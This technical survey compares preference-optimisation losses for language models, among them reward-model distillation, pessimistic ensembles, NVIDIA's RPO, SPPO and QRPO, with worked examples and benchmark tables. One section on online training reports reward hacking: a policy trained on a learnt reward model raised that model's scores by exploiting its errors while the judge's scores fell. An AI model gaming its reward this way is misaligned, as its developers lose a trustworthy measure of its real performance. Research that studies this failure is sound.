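This stage needs no preference labels, because swapping the two completions leaves the loss unchanged, so a developer can add any number of unlabelled pairs. The reward model can also be far larger than the policy, since nobody needs it after training. IPO is nearly a special case of this method. If the winning completion has a reward of 1 and the losing one a reward of 0, the target for every pair is h = 1/β, twice the target that Azar and colleagues derived for IPO.

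### The equivalence theorem

Fisch and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that minimising this loss gives the policy that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty. This follows from the identity used to derive DPO, since only the optimal policy has β·h equal to the reward gap for every pair of completions.

The theorem holds for any finite, deterministic reward, but it requires very diverse data. Every pair of possible completions to every prompt must have some chance of appearing, and the reference policy must give every completion nonzero probability. The proof would work with fewer pairs if they linked all the completions, because the reward differences between A and B and between B and C determine the difference between A and C. But no dataset contains every possible completion, so the guarantee never applies exactly to text.

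Distillation therefore shares a weakness with DPO and IPO, which is that both responses in a pair can become rare together. In the earlier example with the meaningless string D, where the only pair is A and C, the loss at β = 1 is zero whenever A is e^3 (about 20) times as likely as C, even if D has 99.9% of the probability. The finite target only keeps C's probability from falling to zero relative to A's.

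### Gaps carry the reward model's scale and errors

The main objection to training on reward gaps is that applying an increasing function to the rewards can change the gaps, even though it keeps the completions in the same order. A developer can undo multiplication by a constant by changing β, but can't undo other rescalings this way. For example, if we pass the rewards of A, B and C through the logistic function, the ratio of the gap between A and C to the gap between A and B rises from 30 to 56.

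The scale also depends on how the developer trained the reward model. If each comparison has only one label, the gaps between the model's scores may keep growing for as long as training continues, so a target can be finite but still much too large.

Errors in the reward model also affect the distilled policy. Suppose the model overrates C by 2.5 points. The table compares the policies that distillation would reach with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy.

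| | Accurate model | Model that overrates C |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards of A, B and C | 2.0, 1.9, −1.0 | 2.0, 1.9, 1.5 |
| Target for A over B | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Target for B over C | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Target for A over C | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Probabilities of A, B and C | 0.51, 0.46, 0.03 | 0.40, 0.36, 0.24 |
| Net score under the true rewards | 1.57 | 1.22 |

The flawed model still ranks all three completions correctly, so IPO trained on its rankings would reach the same policy as before, with a net score of 1.24. In this case, using the wrong reward gaps gives a slightly worse result than ignoring the gaps.

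Distillation does better when two responses have nearly equal rewards. If the reward model instead overrates B by 0.2, it ranks B above A. Distillation's target for A over B moves only from 0.1 to −0.1, and the net score stays at 1.57. IPO's target moves from 0.5 to −0.5. Distillation copies each error at its actual size. A loss that uses only the order ignores even a large error if the ranking stays the same, and it magnifies a small error that reverses the ranking.

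Mao, Li and colleagues (2024) independently arrived at the same squared loss in *Don't Forget Your Reward Values* and addressed part of the scale problem. Their method, value-based calibration (VCB), divides each reward gap by the standard deviation of the rewards of all the completions sampled for that prompt, so doubling every reward has no effect. But the division also removes the overall spread, so completions with rewards of 0.20, 0.19 and −0.10 would have the same targets as A, B and C. With two completions per prompt, the standard deviation is half the gap, so the target is the same for every pair and the loss depends only on which completion has the higher reward. Mao and colleagues sampled 8 or 16 completions per prompt, which preserves the relative spacing.

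Mao and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data and on Reddit summaries. For DPO, they used completions ranked by the same reward model that VCB used. With GPT-4 as the judge, VCB beat DPO by 6.5 percentage points on dialogue and 20.9 on summaries. Two human annotators also preferred VCB, by 7 and 17 points, but the test used only 100 prompts, so the smaller lead could be chance. The reward model agreed with human preferences 67.8% of the time on dialogue and 73.3% on summaries, and Mao and colleagues attribute VCB's larger lead on summaries to this higher accuracy. The pattern fits the objection, but two datasets are too few to rule out other explanations.

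### Pessimism over a family of reward models

Fisch and colleagues respond to the problem of errors by replacing the single reward model with a set S of plausible ones. They look for the policy that maximises

the smallest value, over r in S, of [expected reward under π − expected reward under π_ref] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

A policy does well on this objective only if every model in S scores it higher than the reference policy. Subtracting the reference policy's reward removes constant differences between the models. A small S may contain no accurate model, while a very large S will contain some model that penalises any change, which keeps the policy at the reference.

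This objective reduces to a simpler one. For a single reward model with optimal policy π_r, the maximum of expected reward minus the KL penalty is β·log Z(x). Subtracting the reference policy's expected reward leaves β·KL(π_ref ‖ π_r). This forward KL divergence averages over completions from the reference policy instead of the policy being trained. The worst case is therefore the reward model whose optimal policy is closest to the reference policy, and that policy is the solution given by Theorem 2.

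Fisch and colleagues then relax the requirement that the policy match one of the models exactly. The loss becomes

smallest distillation loss over the models in S + γ·KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The added term is a constant minus the average log-probability that π assigns to the reference policy's completions. A developer can therefore reduce it by ordinary fine-tuning of π on text generated by the reference policy. In practice, the researchers choose the best-matching reward model separately for each small batch of examples.

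The KL term introduces pessimism even when S contains only one reward model. By Proposition 4, the resulting policy solves the constrained problem for a larger set, which contains every reward model whose reward gaps are within some mean squared distance of the original model's. A larger γ allows a larger distance.

Theorem 2 needs a further condition when S is a finite ensemble. Its proof swaps the maximum over policies with the minimum over reward models, which generally requires S to include every weighted average of its members. For example, suppose the reference policy gives two completions equal probability, one model scores the first 3 points higher, and another scores the second 3 points higher. Keeping the reference policy gives the best worst-case result. The policy given by the theorem is instead optimal under one model and worse than the reference policy under the other. The set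 around a single model in Proposition 4 does include its averages, so the problem arises only for ensembles.

Pessimism would not correct the error in the table above either. If S contains both models, the forward KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.60 for the accurate model's policy and 0.02 for the policy of the model that overrates C, so the method chooses the flawed model. If the flawed model had given C a reward of −4, its policy's divergence would be 1.58 and the method would choose the accurate model. The method protects against reward gaps that are too wide, because those would move the policy too far from the reference, but not against gaps that are too narrow.

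The KL term does help with completions that no pair includes. In the example with D, many policies make A 20 times as likely as C. Among these policies, the forward KL divergence is smallest, at 0.57, when D keeps its reference probability of one third. It rises to 4.5 when D has a probability of 99.9%. In training runs that Fisch and colleagues report in an appendix, the term made the probabilities of both winning and losing completions fall less.

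### Pessimistic DPO and IPO

Fisch and colleagues also add the forward KL term to the ordinary DPO loss, which needs no reward model, and call the result p-DPO. If the KL term uses only the labelled completions, the target for h becomes log(α − 1)/β, where α = β/γ. This target is finite but the same for every pair, so p-DPO still ignores the size of the reward difference.

IPO and distillation both have fixed targets, but they respond differently to consistent labels. With β = 1 and the labels A over B and B over C, IPO fits h = 1.0 for A over C. Adding the label A over C lowers this to 0.67, even though the new label agrees with the other two. Fisch and colleagues prove that the same compression occurs for longer chains. In their numerical tests with three completions, the extra label barely changed p-DPO's solution. Distillation avoids the conflict because a single reward model's gap between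 A and C always equals the sum of its gaps between A and B and between B and C.

### Experiments with biased preference data

To test robustness, Fisch and colleagues trained an "oracle" reward model on the human preferences in the TL;DR summarisation dataset. They used it to relabel every pair and later to evaluate the policies. After relabelling, the longer summary won 61% of the time, where "longer" means having at least 10% more tokens.

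They then selected seven training sets of 30,000 pairs, in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time, in steps of 10 percentage points. Every label still agreed with the oracle, but the choice of pairs could make longer summaries seem better or worse.

All the policies and reward models started from PaLM 2-XS, a small Google language model whose parameter count the researchers don't give. They first trained the policies on human-written summaries, then for 10,000 steps with 16 pairs per step, or about five passes over the data. They tried seven values of β for each method and chose among them using a validation set. The best value changed with the length bias.

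| Method | Target for each pair | Forward KL term | Reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Infinite | No | None |
| IPO | Same finite gap | No | None |
| p-DPO | Same finite gap | Yes | None |
| d-DPO | Reward gap | No | One |
| dp-DPO | Reward gap | Yes | One |
| e-DPO | Reward gap | Yes | Five |

The e-DPO experiments used five reward models, trained on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time, so that the models would differ in how length affected their scores.

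Every method improved on the starting policy. When the longer summary won half the time or less in the training data, all three distillation methods scored significantly higher than DPO and IPO (p < 0.01), and e-DPO was generally the best. This range was harder because the oracle tended to favour longer summaries and the training data did not. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, d-DPO scored highest and significantly beat both baselines. The researchers claim no significant advantage at 60%, the setting closest to the full dataset. Their significance tests account for variation between test examples. They did not study variation between training runs extensively, but pilot results changed little with the random seed.

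They also trained on Anthropic's Helpfulness dataset without introducing a bias, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra judged the results. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the first method won, tied or lost.

| Comparison | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO against starting policy | 64.2 | 1.0 | 34.8 |
| d-DPO against starting policy | 65.6 | 1.0 | 33.3 |
| e-DPO against starting policy | 65.8 | 1.3 | 32.9 |
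| d-DPO against DPO | 48.2 | 3.6 | 48.2 |
| e-DPO against DPO | 49.7 | 3.4 | 46.9 |

Distillation and DPO performed about equally well here. This comparison did not include IPO, but Fisch and colleagues also describe results on unbiased data as similar to IPO's.

### How much came from distillation

Most of the advantage on biased data comes from plain distillation. d-DPO beat DPO and IPO at both ends of the range without pessimism, while p-DPO, which had the KL term but no reward model, did no better than the distillation methods.

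The ensemble added a further gain when the data did not favour long summaries. dp-DPO has the same KL term as e-DPO but only one reward model, so the KL term alone cannot explain e-DPO's lead over it. The reward models also had to differ in a useful way, since an ensemble made from different stages of one reward model's training brought no gain. When the training data favoured short summaries, the e-DPO policy most often matched a reward model trained on a subset that favoured long ones, which offset the bias. Building that ensemble required knowing that length was the misleading feature.

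It also took more computation. Based on the hardware and training speeds in the paper, training one reward model takes about 15% as much computation as training the policy, and training five takes about 75%.

This experiment tests the value of reward gaps better than the comparisons between REBEL and DPO do, because IPO, like d-DPO, uses a squared loss with a finite target. Those features alone therefore can't explain d-DPO's advantage. But the reward model may also rank some pairs differently from their labels, which could have helped d-DPO. Training IPO on the reward model's rankings would have separated the effect of the changed rankings from the effect of the gap sizes.

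### Limiting reliance on the reward model

Later experiments support the idea that a separate reward model learns more than DPO from the same labels. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) generated labels for Anthropic's dialogue data with a known reward model, so they could check estimated preferences against the true probabilities. They trained DPO and a separate preference model from the same Pythia checkpoint, with the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size. The separate model's estimates were closer to the true probabilities than those from DPO's implicit reward, and it was also more accurate on newly generated completions.

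The DP3O method converts the reward model's reward gap into a preference probability and uses that as a soft label for the policy. It mixes this with the original winner-or-loser label to limit the harm from an inaccurate reward model. Suppose the two labels have equal weight and the reward model overrates C. The soft label for A over C is 62%, and the mixture is 81%, which raises the target for β·h from 0.5 to 1.46, closer to the correct value of 3.0. For A over B, however, the mixture raises the target from the correct value of 0.1 to 1.17.

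Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, also combine reward gaps with labels. They argue that e-DPO's practical use is limited because it needs a carefully built ensemble. Their method, DRDO, uses one reward model and no reference policy, and they report that it achieves higher expected rewards than DPO or e-DPO.

Another approach applies pessimism without training separate reward models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses an ensemble of DPO policies and takes the lowest implicit reward for each completion. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), however, staying closer to the reference policy during offline training did not reliably make later online training safer, because the policy could still exploit the reward model's errors on unfamiliar completions.

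## NVIDIA's controlled comparison of order-only and gap-aware losses

Most of the comparisons so far changed both the shape of the loss and the information it used, so it is hard to tell which mattered. Reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), a family of losses from NVIDIA, separates the two. An RPO loss measures the distance between a target and β·h, the gap in the policy's implicit reward. Researchers can change either the target or the distance measure while keeping the other fixed.

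### First use in Nemotron-4 340B

NVIDIA introduced RPO in the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). Most of the chat model's preference data was synthetic. Several models wrote completions, and a reward model ranked most of them. Some losing completions were only slightly worse than the winner and others were far worse, but DPO lowered the probability of both, which the researchers argue made the model "unlearn" good completions. They also saw winning and losing completions both become less probable during DPO training, and found that gains on one benchmark usually came with losses on others.

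NVIDIA trained the model with DPO on 160,000 examples and then ran three rounds of RPO on a set of 300,000. Each RPO round used the previous model as both its starting point and its reference policy. The table shows scores on a corrected version of MT-Bench and on tests of school mathematics, programming and instruction following.

| Benchmark | Before DPO | After DPO | RPO, round 1 | RPO, round 2 | RPO, round 3 |
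|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

The final model beat the DPO model on every measure, including IFEval, where it led by 18 points. But the RPO rounds also had more data, a looser filter on the winning completions and a reference policy that changed. NVIDIA reports no run that continued with DPO under the same conditions, so we can't tell from these scores how much the reward gaps contributed.

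### DPO, IPO and distillation as one loss

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, turned the method into a general framework and used it for controlled experiments. For one pair of completions, the loss is

loss = D[ β·h(y,y′) ‖ t ], with t = reward scale × (r(x,y) − r(x,y′))

The reward scale is a positive number that the developer chooses. The paper writes it as η, but it is not REBEL's step size. Sun and colleagues consider two distances D:

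squared distance = ½·(β·h − t)²

Bernoulli KL = σ(t)·log[σ(t)/σ(β·h)] + σ(−t)·log[σ(−t)/σ(−β·h)]

The Bernoulli KL distance treats t and β·h as reward gaps under the Bradley–Terry model, converts each to a preference probability, and takes the KL divergence between the two. Without the terms that do not depend on the policy, it becomes

−σ(t)·log σ(β·h) − σ(−t)·log σ(−β·h)

This is the average DPO loss when a share σ(t) of annotators prefer y. The reward model's gap therefore acts as a soft label. If t is infinite, the soft label is 100% and the second term disappears, leaving the ordinary DPO loss.

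The table shows the targets for completions A, B and C in the central cases, at a reward scale of 1. Conservative DPO assumes each label is correct with a fixed probability c, here 90%.

| Method | Distance | Target for β·h | A over B | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Bernoulli KL | Infinite | ∞ | ∞ |
| Conservative DPO | Bernoulli KL | log[c/(1−c)] | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| IPO | Squared | ½ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
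| Reward model distillation | Squared | Scaled reward gap | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| RPO in Nemotron-4 | Bernoulli KL | Scaled reward gap | 0.1 | 3.0 |

For IPO, the squared distance equals the loss that Azar and colleagues derived multiplied by β²/2, which leaves the minimum where it was.

Sun and colleagues also include SimPO without its margin, treating it as DPO with a reference log-probability proportional to the completion's length. They acknowledge that this reference isn't a valid probability distribution. The match is also loose because SimPO divides each log-probability by length, whereas DPO subtracts the reference log-probability. The framework doesn't cover every use of reward gaps. In *MaPPO* (2025), the gap adjusts how much the losing completion contributes to the loss, instead of setting a target.

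RPO can use the size of the reward gap only if the dataset includes a reward for each completion. If the rewards are missing, the software described in NVIDIA's *Model Alignment by DPO, RPO, and IPO* substitutes default values, which give every pair the same target. Training then becomes IPO with a different constant if the loss uses the squared distance, or conservative DPO if it uses the Bernoulli KL distance.

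### How the two distances differ

Both distances are zero only when β·h equals t, so a policy that can meet every target has the same optimum under either. They differ in how strongly they push β·h towards a target it has not reached: by t − β·h for the squared distance and σ(t) − σ(β·h) for the Bernoulli KL distance. The last column of the table adds a pair with a reward gap of 12, which would be the gap between A and C if C's reward were −10.

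| Distance and position | Target 0.1 | Target 3.0 | Target 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, β·h = 0 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 12 |
| Bernoulli KL, β·h = 0 | 0.025 | 0.453 | 0.500 |
| Squared, β·h too high by 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bernoulli KL, β·h too high by 0.5 | −0.121 | −0.018 | almost 0 |

With the squared distance, the push grows without limit as the error grows, so a few pairs with very wide gaps can dominate a batch. With the Bernoulli KL distance, the push never exceeds 1. It is also very small when the model overshoots a wide gap, because the overshoot barely changes the preference probability, for example from 95% to 97%. The same overshoot on a near-tie changes the probability more, so the loss corrects it more strongly.

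The reward scale also affects the squared loss and the Bernoulli KL loss differently. In the squared loss, doubling the scale is equivalent to halving β, apart from a constant factor. In the Bernoulli KL loss, it also changes the soft labels. The label for A over B is 52.5% at a scale of 1, 73% at 10, 95% at 30 and almost exactly 100% at 100, so a large scale makes this loss close to DPO.

### Several completions per prompt

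Sun and colleagues extend both distances to any number of completions, K. They call the squared version "sqloo", for squared distance with leave-one-out. For each completion, let

d = β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − reward scale × r(x,y)

The loss compares each completion's d with the average d of the others:

sqloo = ½ · sum over completions of (d − average d of the other completions)²

With two completions, each has only one other to compare with. The sum contains (d₁ − d₂)² twice, and the factor of ½ leaves

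(d₁ − d₂)² = (β·h − reward scale × reward gap)²

At a reward scale of 1, this is the loss Fisch and colleagues use for distillation. With four completions, expanding the squares shows that sqloo is 2/9 of that loss summed over all six pairs.

sqloo is equivalent to RLOO if the current policy generates new completions for every gradient step. The gradient changes each completion's log-probability in proportion to the average d of the others minus its own d. At a reward scale of 1, −d is the completion's reward minus the KL penalty term β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. The change is therefore proportional to the completion's penalised reward minus the average for the others, as in RLOO. REBEL's regression matches RLOO only on the first step of each round.

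The Bernoulli KL distance becomes a KL divergence between two distributions over the K completions. Each completion's share is proportional to the exponential of its scaled reward in the target distribution and of its implicit reward in the policy's distribution. With A, B and C and a reward scale of 1, the target shares are 0.51, 0.46 and 0.03, and the policy's shares are one third each at the start of training. The weights on the three log-probabilities are the target shares minus the policy shares, or +0.18, +0.13 and −0.31. Under sqloo, the weights are proportional to 1.55, 1.40 and −2.95. If C's reward fell to −10, the KL weights would barely change, while the sqloo weight on C would grow fourfold.

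### The offline experiment

Sun and colleagues argue that common benchmarks are a poor way to compare losses because they are only indirectly linked to the training data. In a trial run, MT-Bench scores fluctuated too much to show any trend, even while the reward the model was trained on rose steadily. They therefore used one reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, to label the training data and evaluate the results. This model stands in for human annotators, and its scores are by definition the annotators' true preferences.

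Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 100,000 answers from Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct. Each model then wrote several completions to each of 120,000 prompts from real chat users. In each pair, the winner was the completion with the highest reward and the loser was a random one. They trained with each loss for one pass over the data and chose the settings and checkpoint that gave the highest reward on validation prompts.

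The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the judge scored the trained model above the starting model. The test set has 1,024 prompts from the same source as the training data, and the AlpacaEval set has 805 prompts from a different source. The 8B figures are averages over three runs with 95% confidence intervals, and each 70B figure comes from a single run.

| Loss | Completions per prompt | 8B, test | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, test | 70B, AlpacaEval |
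|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2 | 70.5 ± 1.2 | 71.6 ± 2.0 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| SimPO | 2 | 71.6 ± 1.1 | 72.0 ± 1.6 | 79.6 | 77.0 |
| RPO, Bernoulli KL | 2 | 69.1 ± 1.5 | 72.8 ± 0.8 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
| RPO, Bernoulli KL | 4 | 70.2 ± 1.5 | 72.3 ± 0.3 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| RPO, squared | 2 | 63.3 ± 1.3 | 62.8 ± 0.2 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| RPO, squared | 4 | 60.1 ± 0.3 | 63.8 ± 1.1 | 76.1 | 73.4 |

DPO and the Bernoulli KL loss with two completions use the same distance and the same pairs, so they differ only in the target. At 8B, DPO did slightly better on the test prompts and slightly worse on AlpacaEval, with overlapping confidence intervals on both. At 70B, DPO led by 3.0 points on the test prompts and 1.3 on AlpacaEval. These leads may be due to chance, because with about 1,000 prompts each win rate has a standard error of more than one point, even before counting variation between training runs. The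 results show no sign that knowing the size of the reward gap helped, even though conditions were unusually favourable to it: the gaps came from the judge itself and contained no errors.

The choice of distance mattered more. With the same reward gaps, the squared loss trailed the Bernoulli KL loss by 5.8 points on the 8B test and 6.6 points on the 70B test. Average rewards gave the same ranking. At 8B, DPO and the Bernoulli KL loss both raised the average on the test prompts from 5.28 to 5.50, while the squared loss raised it to 5.45. Using four completions instead of two made no consistent difference.

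Fisch and colleagues found that the squared loss with two completions roughly matched DPO on unbiased data. In NVIDIA's comparison, the same loss did clearly worse than DPO, even though NVIDIA's data had no deliberate bias either.

### Possible reasons why the gaps did not help

Sun and colleagues do not test why DPO kept up without the gaps. The explanations that follow are conjectures.

The evaluation may have favoured DPO because it measured reward without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the three-completion example, a policy that always answers A earns more reward than the best policy under the KL penalty. Pushing near-tied completions too far apart therefore doesn't lower the score and may even raise it. Since the judge also defined the true reward, a policy couldn't lose points by exploiting the judge's errors.

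Early stopping may also have protected DPO, as it would in the example with one label per pair. Each run made only one pass over the data, and Sun and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest validation reward.

Another possibility is that tuning made the Bernoulli KL loss behave like DPO. Sun and colleagues searched over reward scales from 1 to 100. If the differences between the trained and starting models are normally distributed, the 8B results for DPO suggest a typical reward gap of about 0.4. A gap of 0.4 gives a soft label of 60% at a scale of 1, but 98% at a scale of 10. The paper doesn't report which scale worked best, but if it was above 10, most of the soft labels were close to DPO's hard labels.

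The model may also have recovered some of the missing information through its shared parameters. The judge always labels a given pair the same way, but completions like A may beat completions like B on some prompts and lose on others.

The squared loss's result needs a separate explanation, since this loss used the same reward gaps as the Bernoulli KL loss. Perhaps a minority of pairs with very wide gaps dominated its updates. The search over settings may also have favoured the Bernoulli KL loss. The ratio of the reward scale to β determines how large h must be for each reward gap. Sun and colleagues searched ratios from 10 to about 330 for the squared loss and from 100 to 100,000 for the Bernoulli KL loss. They also had two settings to adjust for the Bernoulli KL loss, but only one for the squared loss.

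A run with IPO would have helped to decide between these explanations. IPO uses the squared distance with a constant target, so a poor result would have suggested that the distance caused the deficit, and a good result that the varying targets did. The paper asks in its introduction whether DPO, IPO or SimPO performs best, and includes IPO in its table of targets, but does not test it. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* says that findings about IPO should carry over to other losses to some extent. If that were true here, the squared distance alone would not explain the deficit.

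These results measure how well each loss raises one reward model's score. In the REBEL experiments, GPT-4's preferences often differed between methods with almost equal rewards, so a human or a different model might rank NVIDIA's losses differently.

### Online training and a learnt reward model

Sun and colleagues also trained with four new completions per prompt at every step. The rewards came from the judge in some runs and from a reward model in others. They built the reward model from the starting model and trained it on the preference dataset.

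| Online loss | Source of rewards | 8B, test | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, test | 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPO, Bernoulli KL | Judge | 78.6 ± 0.1 | 77.9 ± 1.0 | 85.7 | 85.5 |
| RPO, squared (RLOO) | Judge | 77.9 ± 0.5 | 74.8 ± 1.1 | 78.5 | 76.1 |
| RPO, Bernoulli KL | Learnt model | 57.3 ± 1.6 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 52.9 | 52.2 |
| RPO, squared (RLOO) | Learnt model | 57.3 ± 1.2 | 56.7 ± 0.9 | 52.6 | 53.8 |

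With the judge's rewards, online training beat offline training for both distances at both sizes. The Bernoulli KL loss beat the squared loss by 0.7 points on the test prompts at 8B and by 7.2 points at 70B. At 70B, reward rose faster with the Bernoulli KL loss than with the squared loss, while KL divergence from the starting model grew more slowly. Several of the squared-loss runs at 70B crashed during training, but none of the Bernoulli KL runs did.

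Both online losses use the judge's rewards, and Sun and colleagues did not run DPO online, so this comparison does not test gap-aware training against order-only training. The Bernoulli KL loss may even have done better because it uses less of the gap. Its reward scale at 70B was between 10 and 30, and at those scales a completion whose reward is 0.4 higher than another's receives at least 98% of the probability shared between the two. The search at 70B also covered different ranges of the ratio of reward scale to β for the two losses, and these ranges overlapped only at 1,000.

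With a learnt reward model, the gains nearly disappeared, and the 70B models beat the starting model on only about 53% of test prompts. DPO, which trained directly on the same kind of preference data, reached 81.7%. Sun and colleagues attribute the small gains to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors. During training, the learnt model's rewards kept rising while the judge's rewards fell.

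Sun and colleagues' result is consistent with the success Fisch and colleagues had with learnt reward models, because offline training gives the policy no chance to generate new completions that the reward model overrates. Sun and colleagues did not try the learnt model offline, the setting that matters to a developer who has labels but no scores. They still recommend offline RPO with the Bernoulli KL distance for projects with plenty of human labelling, although DPO did about as well in their tests and needs no reward model.

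Repeating the process with an updated reference policy helped whether or not the loss used reward gaps. Over three rounds of offline DPO, the 8B model scored 68.0%, 76.1% and 83.0% on the test prompts. Over three rounds of offline RPO with the Bernoulli KL distance, the 70B model scored 75.9%, 85.2% and 90.3%. These results can't be used to rank the losses because the model sizes differ, but they suggest that repeated rounds could account for much of the improvement after DPO in Nemotron-4. The first 70B round also scored 2.8 points below the 78.7% in the main table for the same loss with two completions. That gap is nearly as large as DPO's lead at that size, although the two runs may have used different settings.

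### Later NVIDIA models

NVIDIA continued to use RPO for some models. In *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), two rounds of online RPO raised a 49-billion-parameter model's Arena Hard score from 69.1 to 88.1. The reward scale was 3.0 and β was 0.00001, so a reward gap of 0.1 gave a target of h = 30,000. Training could not get near this target, as in REBEL's chat experiment with a very large η. The researchers used offline RPO for the smallest model in the family and GRPO for the largest. They report no comparison with DPO.

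In *Nemotron-H* (2025), NVIDIA compared a standard transformer with a hybrid design at 8 billion parameters, picking the best model of each type from candidates trained with RPO or DPO. The best transformer was trained with three rounds of offline RPO, and the best hybrid with two rounds of DPO. Their benchmark results were comparable, but the losses cannot be compared directly because the architectures differed.

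For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA used GRPO and trained a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its assessment of a completion. The researchers cite evidence that such models generalise better than Bradley–Terry reward models and reduce the risk of reward hacking.

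## Reward regression without paired completions

DPO, REBEL, distillation and RPO all compare completions to the same prompt, which cancels the partition function. A method that trains on one completion at a time has to deal with it directly. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives each completion its own target:

β·log[π(y|x)/π_anchor(y|x)] = r(x,y) − β·log Z(x)

Here π_anchor is either the original reference policy or the current policy at the start of a round. The squared difference between the two sides is a loss that needs no second completion but does need a value for Z(x).

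An error in the estimate of log Z shifts the targets of all completions to the prompt by the same amount. For A, B and C, with β = 1 and a uniform anchor, the correct value of log Z is 1.57. The table shows the effect of an estimate that is 0.6 too high or too low.

| Value used for log Z | Target for A | Target for B | Target for C | Total probability if all targets are met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
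| 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.93 | −1.97 | 1.83 |
| 1.57 (correct) | 0.43 | 0.33 | −2.57 | 1.00 |
| 2.17 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −3.17 | 0.55 |

The gaps between the targets stay at 0.1 and 3.0, but the probabilities no longer add up to one. If log Z is too low, no policy can meet all the targets. If it is too high, a language model can meet them by moving the remaining 45% of its probability to completions outside the training data.

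With the correct value of log Z, this kind of regression controls the probability of unseen completions better than training on pairs does, because the rewards of those completions affect log Z. In the earlier example with A, C and the meaningless string D, suppose that D also has a reward of −1.0. Then log Z is 1.00, and the targets for A and C fix their probabilities at 91% and 4.5%, which leaves 4.5% for D. Training only on the gap between A and C would allow D to have 99.9%.

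Matrenok and colleagues give another argument for single completions. A pairwise loss pushes the two completions in opposite directions even when both are better than what the policy usually writes.

### SPPO: a constant partition function

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, replace log Z with a constant. Their method, SPPO, uses a completion's win rate against the current policy as its reward. If P is that win rate and η is the step size, the loss is

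loss = (log[π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)] − η·(P − ½))²

This sets log Z to η/2. REBEL's version for preferences uses the difference between two win rates instead, so it needs no such assumption.

Wu and colleagues justify the constant with two extreme cases. If every preference between two completions is a coin flip, each completion wins about half its comparisons, and log Z approaches η/2 as the number of completions grows. If the completions have a strict order, their win rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and log Z approaches log[(e^η − 1)/η]. At η = 1 the second limit is 0.54, close to the constant. But the experiments used η = 1,000, where the limits are 500 and 993.

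At that setting, many targets are impossible to reach. A's win rate against a uniform policy over A, B and C is 0.659, so SPPO's target for its log-ratio is 159. The log-ratio cannot exceed log 3, or 1.10, the value at which A has all the probability. The loss therefore works mostly as a policy gradient that pushes each completion's log-probability in proportion to P − ½. Wu and colleagues accept this reading and argue that the constant is a baseline, which does not have to be exact. But that argument requires random samples from the current policy, and they trained on the best and worst of five samples.

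They started from Mistral 7B Instruct and ran three rounds, each with about 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compared the five completions for each prompt with one another. They also ran DPO and IPO in the same loop, so this experiment does have order-only baselines. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates in per cent and average answer lengths in characters.

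| Method | Length-adjusted, round 1 | Length-adjusted, round 2 | Length-adjusted, round 3 | Raw, round 3 | Length, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.8 | 24.2 | 22.3 | 23.4 | 2,189 |
| IPO | 23.8 | 21.1 | 20.1 | 22.5 | 2,760 |
| SPPO | 24.8 | 26.9 | 28.5 | 31.0 | 2,163 |

SPPO kept improving while DPO and IPO got worse. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, three rounds of DPO cut the score from 41.9 to 32.3, while SPPO raised it slightly to 42.7. But the DPO baseline was weak. A public model from the company Snorkel, trained with three rounds of DPO from the same starting point, scored 26.4% on the length-adjusted measure and 30.2% on the raw one, which reduces SPPO's lead over DPO to 2.1 and 0.8 points.

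It is also unclear how much of the lead comes from knowing the size of the preference. With a hard label, and β = 1/η, the SPPO loss for a pair is

(β·log-ratio of winner − ½)² + (β·log-ratio of loser + ½)²

This sets the same target gap of 1 as the IPO loss that Wu and colleagues used, but it also sets a target for each completion. They did not train SPPO on hard labels, so their results don't separate the effect of these individual targets from that of the win rates. They did try estimating each win rate from the selected pair alone instead of all five completions, still using PairRM's probabilities rather than hard labels. The trained model's length-adjusted win rate hardly changed (28.3% against 28.5%), although its raw win rate fell from 31.0% to 28.2%.

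*S-SPPO* (2026) keeps the self-play loop but adjusts the distance between P and ½ according to how similar the two completions are in meaning.

### QRPO: a reward with a known partition function

Matrenok and colleagues avoid the assumption by changing the reward. They start from the fact that Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over completions from the reference policy, so it depends only on how those completions' rewards are distributed. Estimating that average from samples can be practically impossible. If rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, most of the average comes from completions whose rewards are about 10 standard deviations above the mean, which the reference policy produces roughly once in 10^23 attempts. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10^40 samples.

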